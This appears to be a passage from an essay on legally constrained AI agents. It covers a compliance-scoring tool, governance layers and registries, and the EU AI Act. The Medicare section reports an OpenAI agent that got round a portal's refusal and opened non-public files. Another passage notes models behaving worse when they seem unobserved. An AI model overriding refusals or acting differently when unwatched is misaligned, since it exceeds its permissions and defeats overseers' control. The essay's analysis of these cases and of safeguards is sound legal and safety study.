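Some researchers use a language model to judge compliance rather than to act. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, October 2026) describes ComplianceAgent, which scores a text from 0 (a grave violation) to 1 (full conformity). Its thirteen legal instruments are three Canadian texts, four Quebec statutes, three documents from the city of Trois-Rivières and three international agreements. If a text scores 0.80 or less, the program rewrites it up to three times, explains the score, and refers the case to a person if the score stays low.

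Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault tested the scoring on fifteen invented government statements, which a language model wrote and they labelled. ComplianceAgent classified all fifteen correctly, scoring the five lawful statements between 0.90 and 0.98 and the ten unlawful ones at 0.05 or less. With so few texts, its true accuracy could be as low as 80 per cent. For lawful texts alone, the paper's 95 per cent interval allows for a false-alarm rate as high as 43 per cent, though a program with that rate would classify all five correctly only about 6 per cent of the time.

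The unlawful statements were also easy to spot. One announced a total embargo on medicines for civilians, and another threatened cyberattacks on a state unless it signed a trade agreement within 48 hours. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault concede that the model may have recognised such violations without consulting the laws. This is likely, because the scoring step never searches the laws for the provisions relevant to a particular text. The program divides the thirteen instruments into 847 passages, but the scoring step always receives the same summary of three passages, which the program picked with the query "what are the key points of this document?"

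The scores are a poor measure of uncertainty. A score of 0.5 means partial compliance, not an even chance that the text is lawful, so a clear but minor breach and a baffling clause could get the same score. When the researchers repeated the test five times on three texts, the scores varied by at most 0.07, which shows that they are consistent but not that they are accurate. The paper's "calibration rate" of 100 per cent means only that each score fell in a range the researchers had chosen in advance. They included no borderline texts and list them among their first priorities for later work.

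ComplianceAgent's rewriting step, which has not yet been evaluated, could do harm. Suppose a care company's policy says that its robots hand over tablets before checking for consent. ComplianceAgent might rewrite the sentence so that the check comes first. The text would then pass, but the robots would still hand over the tablets before checking. Software meant to correct an agent's actions has to change what the agent does, so improving the description does not help.

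### A refused request on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, during a training exercise, an OpenAI agent looking for information on Australian medical spending requested data from a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal denied the request, and the agent then got round the restriction and opened non-public files. It also used three other Australian government websites, where officials said its access was authorised.

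OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later, through a general inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal. The incident became public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable". He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. The government set up a task force, began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency, and said it would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later used emails and text messages to describe delays and worries in Canberra.

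The harm seems to have been limited. Officials said the portal holds aggregated statistics rather than individual patients' records, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI also said its models "took actions we did not intend".

The hardest legal question is whether anyone knew the access was unauthorised, as offences of unauthorised access commonly require. OpenAI says that none of its staff intended the access, and a court could not convict the agent because it is not a person. Under the approach of O'Keefe and colleagues, a court could say that the agent knew, because the refusal was in its input. The court could then ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to train and contain an agent that would respect a refusal. OpenAI may be liable under existing law on other grounds, such as negligence, but that depends on facts the investigation has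 yet to establish. A separate question is whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the access in August, and to whom.

In this incident, the agent completed a lawful task by unlawful means. Nobody appears to have asked for non-public files, so the case does not fit the picture of a henchman that breaks the law on its principal's orders. It is closer to the photographs than to the laws-of-war requests. A single case cannot show how often agents do this, but it does show that a test of whether agents refuse illegal instructions would miss an important kind of breach.

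It was also a failure on the simplest kind of regulated action, since the only condition was permission and the portal had just denied it. A conventional program between the agent and the internet could treat every refusal as final until a person overrode it. This rule would block some harmless retries, such as those after a mistyped address, but a designer can specify it exactly and check it.

### What the user meant by "don't worry"

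Language-model agents should have an advantage with nested beliefs because their input can describe a situation in ordinary words. A transcript might record that the patient nodded, and that the day before she had asked her daughter whether the robot "tells on people". A model could connect the two and infer that her nod may not be real consent, without anyone first having to define a measure for her fear or write it as a formula.

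Good answers to the usual puzzles would not show that current models do this reliably. So many books and websites repeat the story of Sally and the two boxes that a model may have learned the answer along with the story. A model can also explain correctly what Sally believes and then, when acting as an agent, ignore what a patient believes. Similarly, in the copyright results, the models could use the notices when reminded but often didn't when nobody mentioned them.

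Copyright-Bench contains an unintended ambiguity. A user who says "don't worry about licences" may mean that they don't care about the law, or that they have already bought the rights. Hui and colleagues count any copyrighted picture as a violation, which is fair for an agent that has seen no licence. But a careful human assistant would wonder whether the user believed they had the rights, and would probably ask. The agents had tools for listing files, viewing images and reading notices, but they could finish the task only by submitting a picture.

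A better test of consent could use the method of the paired photographs. The agent would be given two transcripts of the medication robot, identical except for one line. In the first, the patient hears the robot name the drug. In the second, a passing lorry drowns out the name, and she thanks the robot for her vitamin. The agent should hand over the tablet in the first case and explain again in the second. It would be scored on what it did with the tablet, not on how well it wrote about informed consent. Neither Copyright-Bench nor ComplianceAgent includes a pair of this kind.

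Skill at this test would also bring a risk. An agent must estimate what a patient has and hasn't seen to notice that the patient has misunderstood, and an agent that can do this can probably also estimate what an inspector has seen. The models that behaved worse outside apparent tests were already responding to signs of who might be watching.

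## What a framework for legally constrained agents would require

An agent that can guess what an inspector has seen needs limits that hold even when it is not being observed. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse illegal orders. To build such an agent, a designer needs to work out what a program must represent in order to obey a legal rule. The features that legal rules share are a better guide to this than any single moral theory.

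### Authority comes before cost

If somebody sells a house without the owner's authority, the buyer generally does not get the house, however good the price. Authority is a condition of validity, so an act without it has no legal effect. An unlicensed driver, by contrast, still reaches the destination, but commits an offence however well they drive. In both cases, the benefits of the act do not make up for the missing authority or licence.

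Rules of this kind are old. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) describes a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. The ruler held one half and a commander in the town of Du held the other. The commander could not mobilise fifty or more armoured troops until the halves were matched, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire. Without that signal, he had to wait even if he had a good military reason to act.

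They also cite a story by the historian Sima Qian, in which a general doubts an order although the tally matches. The man who brought it had come with a single carriage to take over an army of 100,000. The general was right to be suspicious, because the newcomer's allies had stolen the tally. Similarly, if a medication robot received a prescription for ten times the usual dose, it should ask the pharmacist even if the signature passed a check of authority.

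Authority can also end before everyone hears about it. In the English case of Drew v Nunn (1879), a man presented somebody as his agent and then became insane, which ended the agent's actual authority. The court still held him to a deal with a trader who had no notice of this. If a doctor withdraws a prescription at 8.05, a robot hands over the tablet at 8.06, and the news reaches the robot at 8.07, a court would want to know both when the prescription was withdrawn and when the robot received the news.

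### Intending, knowing and "ought to have known"

Suppose the robot hands over a second tablet and the patient collapses. A court cannot imprison the robot, so it will look at the people behind it, whose liability may depend on their state of mind. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) describes how criminal law ranks mental states for a given harm, with intent the most serious, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A care company that programmed the robot to overdose a troublesome patient would have acted with intent. If it knew that the log sometimes lost entries and kept the robot running, it might be reckless. If it never tested the log, it might be negligent, because negligence depends on what a reasonable actor would have done, whatever the company believed.

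Under the Civil Liability Act 2002 of New South Wales, a person can be negligent only about a risk that they knew or ought to have known about. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions mean that any deployer ought to know about the risk of such harm, even if nobody could have predicted the exact act. If courts agree, a company could not defend itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable, though it could still argue that it took reasonable precautions. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet tested that claim.

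Courts may also need evidence of what the agent itself was doing. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a BDI agent's intentions are straightforward to find, whereas a learning agent plans implicitly. It therefore proposes measuring how far a learning agent's behaviour counts as intentional, using a probabilistic model of the agent's environment. *Operational Agency* (2026) starts from the goal engineers gave the system. If a company sets a system to maximise engagement "at all costs" and harmful content foreseeably follows, that might show recklessness or negligence by the company, but not a specific intent to harm. A care company that rewarded its robot for every tablet swallowed could be in the same position if the robot learned to pester patients who had refused.

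O'Keefe and colleagues' option of dropping the mental element for machines doesn't suit acts that are wrong only because of their purpose. A robot that gives a patient a sedative at ten in the evening may be treating her if the purpose is to help her sleep, but abusing her if it is to stop her ringing the bell. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that the common-law duty to act honestly is highly relevant to AI agents because they can already deceive people, for example by strategically withholding information. If the patient thought the sedative was a vitamin, the robot would have to notice her mistake and correct it to comply with that duty.

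### Exceptions, borders and amendments

In 1986, Marek Sergot and Robert Kowalski encoded the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program, showing that a program could represent a statute with exceptions. Exceptions may have their own exceptions, so a designer can't rank rules by a simple formula such as "a prohibition always overrides a permission". Several standard access-control languages offer that formula, but it would disable every emergency clause that permits what a general rule forbids.

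Exceptions also vary between countries. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that German law at the time did not let drivers break the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, on the grounds that nobody may endanger one person to save another. A self-driving ambulance might therefore have to change how fast it drives when it crosses a border.

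The law also changes, sometimes retrospectively. Suppose the robot hands over a tablet at 9.20 on 3 March, when the rules allow it until 9.30. In April, the legislature moves the deadline to 9.00 with effect from 1 March. A log that records only "deadline met" is now misleading. Blycha and colleagues argue that a legal record needs two dates, one for when the provision applied to the act and one for the version in force when the program evaluated it. With both, an investigator could see that the robot followed the rule as it stood in March.

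Some of the necessary data is already available. Australia's federal register has a free interface that lets software retrieve national legislation as it stood on a given day. Singapore's website shows past versions of its statutes but has no published interface, and the authoritative text is in the government gazette. An amendment may take effect before even a good register publishes it.

Vague terms such as "with food" and "reasonable care" are harder to encode than dates because applying them takes judgement. Several governments have turned regulations into code, but most of these projects are pilots that focus on prescriptive rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit.

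### Records and somebody who answers

SLEEC rules can already express the deadlines that the law sets, but courts and tribunals also need to establish afterwards what happened and who was responsible. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline responsible for them.

Assigning liability is harder when several people contributed to an error. The Tang Code, a seventh-century Chinese legal code, divided liability for an official error among the grades of officials who had handled the matter, and treated the official who originated the error as the principal offender. A robot could give a double dose because a doctor wrote an ambiguous prescription, a pharmacy filled the wrong compartment, a developer's program misread the log, or a nurse forgot to make an entry. To apply anything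 like the Tang rule, a court would need a record of what each person did and what the robot received from them.

### Six parts of a design

These legal features suggest a design with six parts:

| Part | What it does | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm base | Stores each rule with its source, jurisdiction, rank, exceptions, deadlines and dates | Source labels in Arkin's governor, deadlines in SLEEC rules, dated legislation online | One maintained database with all of these |
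| Beliefs | Represent how sure the agent is and what it thinks others believe | Probabilities in some systems, nested beliefs in others | Reliable estimates of what a patient believes |
| Authority check | Removes options that the agent has no authority to take | Programs that block actions without a permit | Agreed treatment of permission that has just ended |
| Choice rule | Picks among the remaining options | Expected cost, worst case, hypothetical retrospection | Costs that a regulator would accept |
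| Inquiry and handover | Finds out more or refers the decision to a person | Requests for human approval | Evidence that people decide well when requests are frequent |
| Log | Records facts, beliefs, rule versions and reasons | Ethical black boxes, enforcement logs | A record of what the people involved understood |

The authority check has to run before the choice rule and separately from it, so that no benefit can outweigh a missing prescription. The norm base supplies the conditions for this check, some of which refer to beliefs, as in Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic.

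The architecture that Dennis and Fisher proposed in 2018 could accommodate much of this. They suggested that the evidence sent to the central arbiter could include how certain the evidence is, how severe an effect would be and how many people it would affect. They also expected the arbiter's rules to become complicated. GenEth, a program that learns ethical preferences from experts, needed 13 regions to compare actions in a fairly simple robot demonstration.

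### Has she already taken it?

The medication robot again finds the compartment empty and the log blank, and it has a spare tablet. Suppose there is a 0.15 chance that the patient has already taken today's dose. A double dose counts as a loss of 20 and a missed dose as a loss of 1. The robot can also take a few minutes to find out for certain, for example by asking the night nurse, which counts as a loss of 0.2. All these numbers are invented.

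| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give the spare tablet | 0.15 × 20 | 3 |
| Withhold it | 0.85 × 1 | 0.85 |
| Check, then do what the answer requires | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The robot should check whether she has taken the dose. If *p* is the probability that she has, the expected loss is 20*p* for giving the tablet, 1 − *p* for withholding it and 0.2 for checking. Checking therefore has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between 0.01 and 0.8, so the answer does not depend much on the exact probability. A robot that compared worst cases would also check, since the worst-case losses are 20, 1 and 0.2 respectively.

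Real checks are less reliable. If the nurse gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, the expected loss from checking is 0.2 + 0.05 × (3 + 0.85) ≈ 0.39, which is still the lowest figure. At an error rate of about 17 per cent, following her answer would be no better than withholding the tablet.

With a different drug, acting without a check can be the better choice. Suppose a missed dose could cause a seizure and has a loss of 20, while a double dose is nearly harmless and has a loss of 1. Giving the tablet now has an expected loss of 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 for checking. But if the law requires the robot to consult the nurse whenever the log is blank, it must do so anyway. A duty to inquire can therefore come from the choice rule, when checking has the lower expected loss, or from the norm base, whatever the expected losses are.

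Suppose the prescription has lapsed and no emergency exception applies. Before the robot calculates anything, the authority check removes the option of giving the tablet. Even if the harm of a missed dose were set at 1,000, so that withholding came to 850 and giving to 3, the robot could not lawfully give the tablet. Harm that high would still be a reason to call an ambulance instead of leaving a message for the doctor.

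The robot may also be unsure whether the prescription is valid. A designer could require a new confirmation from the prescription register just before each handover and treat no reply as a refusal, since neither banning all risk of an unlawful dose nor allowing a small amount of risk each day works well. The robot can meet this condition without estimating a probability, though the doctor might still withdraw the prescription a second later. Lawmakers would have to decide who bears that small risk. They might also want an exception for days when the register is out of service, like the Qin rule's exception for beacon fires.

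### Putting the enforcement outside the agent

An authority check is of little use if the agent can bypass it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate governance layer for robots. The agent can only propose an action. Each action belongs to a package that lists its preconditions, required permissions, level of risk and any way to reverse it. The layer then allows, modifies or denies the action, or refers it to a person, and can pause or stop the robot once the action has begun. For the medication robot, the package for handing over a tablet could list a valid prescription as a precondition.

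A proof shows that no request reaches the robot's hardware without passing the layer's checks, provided the layer is the only route to the hardware. In simulation, the layer blocked 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. The checks presumably approved the rest by mistake, since the proof rules out a bypass.

Simpler filters blocked forbidden requests just as well as the layer did. The layer's extra benefit came after an action had started. When conditions drifted during a task, ungoverned robots always continued unsafely, whereas governed ones did so 22.2 per cent of the time. The layer's monitor detected 61.3 per cent of violations, but this figure mostly reflects how Qin and colleagues modelled detection, as a random draw with a preset chance of success that averaged 0.6 across their simulated environments. They note that repeated checks improve the odds. Three independent checks at 0.6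 would catch 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 per cent of violations, but three checks using the same dirty camera would probably all miss the same violation.

The layer also recovered from 90.7 per cent of failures. Recovery would help if the robot carried a cup to the wrong room, but it cannot retrieve a tablet the patient has swallowed, so the conditions on an irreversible act must be met before the robot performs it.

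The layer does not establish on whose behalf the robot acts. Blycha and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that uses only approved websites but places an order above its spending limit. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, published in November 2026, is meant to cover such cases:

1. An independent registry links each agent to an identified legal person.
2. That person, alone or with other parties, signs instruments that define the agent's authority. They combine ordinary legal text with clauses that a program can run, and can refer to the legislation and court decisions that apply.
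3. A component called the legal interlock evaluates each act before it happens. It allows the act, denies it, refers it to a responsible person or forwards it to a central service that holds the current legal records.
4. The interlock records the verdict, the time and the version of each clause and law that it applied.

If somebody revokes an agent's authority, the system also revokes the authority of any agents it created, and records how long the original agent keeps acting after its authority legally ends. A component that learns from people's decisions can make the limits stricter but can never loosen them.

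In the medication example, the doctor's withdrawal at 8.05 would reach the interlock, which would deny the handover. If the robot had lost its connection, the interlock would use its latest copy of the instruments for as long as they allowed. If they allowed ten minutes, the interlock could still permit the handover of an unauthorised tablet at 8.06.

AULA covers more of the legal features than the robot layer does, but there is less evidence for it. Blycha and colleagues report that simulations are under way and give no quantitative results. They say the architecture can rule out certain failures, but they describe these as design claims that still need a formal specification and an account of possible attacks. They also invite governments and companies to commercial discussions, so independent tests would be welcome. Registration does not stop an operator who wants to break the law from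 running an unregistered agent. Other parties can refuse to deal with that agent, but this does not protect a patient whose family has bought one.

### What nobody has formalised

Critics can object that an outside layer enforces only what someone has put into a form it can evaluate. The guarantees from Qin and colleagues assume policies that never contradict each other and that cover every capability and environment. This is a strong assumption, since Feng and colleagues found many faults in rules that their authors had already reviewed. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check. Blycha and colleagues concede that an online shop's agent could respect its price ceiling and list of approved customers while misleading every customer.

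Their main reply, which concerns vague terms, is to propose "paired" drafting, in which the code doesn't try to restate the legal text. A contract could require an agent to act "as a good agent", while a separate clause could require it to call home five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers. The second clause requires specific conduct that a program can check, without defining a good agent, and a court can still apply the broader standard later.

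The medication robot could treat consent in this way, with the legal text keeping the words "informed consent" and the code making the robot name the drug, explain its purpose, wait for an answer and call a nurse if the patient gets the name wrong. This is a good answer to the claim that vague law cannot guide a program at all. But a confused patient could repeat the drug's name correctly, and the robot would pass the coded check without having her consent. AULA allows a person or an AI model to assess the same act against the broader text, which might catch this case but would bring back the errors of human or machine judgement.

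Another reply is that the system can refer anything unclear to a person. Suppose a company has 200 medication robots that each ask for help three times a day, and each request takes two minutes to review. That makes 600 requests and 20 hours of work a day, with many of the requests arriving together at breakfast time. Tired reviewers tend to approve whatever appears on the screen. When there are too many requests, AULA can narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver, and it records who approved what. Blycha and colleagues admit that the quality of a reviewer's judgement remains outside the architecture. The shop agent might also set misleading prices without asking anyone, because setting prices is within its authority.

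Blycha and colleagues also rely on several layers of safeguards. If three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of unlawful acts, only 0.1 per cent get past all three. But if all three use the same faulty log, as many as 10 per cent could get through. They recognise this and recommend separating the safeguards across different mechanisms, AI models and organisations. None of these replies shows that a layer can enforce a requirement nobody thought of.

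### Certification in stages

Certification gives somebody outside the company a chance to find such omissions before the robot goes into use. Fisher and colleagues stress that certification is a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Most of the standards they discuss barely cover autonomy or uncertainty. The researchers propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers and working out how to certify each one.

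A regulator may need to know an agent's reasons for breaking the law. A car may break the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit, or because it has concluded that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The recorded speed could be the same in both cases, but the first calls for better maps or sensors, and the second for a decision about whether the law should allow an exception.

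A regulator could also certify a robot for only a few tasks at first. Fisher and colleagues observe that a system with a narrower range of functions may be able to operate more independently. The medication robot might begin with reminders, then hand over one low-risk drug with a nurse present, and later do so alone. Each stage would provide evidence for approving the next. The robot would still need the authority check at every handover, because a long record of safe operation cannot establish that today's prescription is valid.

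### Logs and human oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act already requires something like two of the six parts. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for the tendency to trust them too much, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

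These duties will apply later than lawmakers planned. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July. For systems the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as some used in recruitment or credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The medication robot would probably belong to the second group if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

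The proposed log goes further than the Act, which doesn't expressly require a general high-risk system to record which version of a law it applied or what information it held about a patient's consent. Six months may also be too short a retention period, since injured people often have years to sue. But keeping detailed health records longer creates privacy risks, and data-protection law limits how long a company may keep them. A designer could store the rule versions and verdicts longer than the recordings of what the patient said.

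Human oversight also has to respect the limits of each person's authority. A night supervisor should be able to stop the robot at any time, but she cannot renew a lapsed prescription by pressing "override". A well-designed override would let her confirm that the patient has eaten, which she can see for herself, but would send the prescription to somebody with the legal power to renew it.
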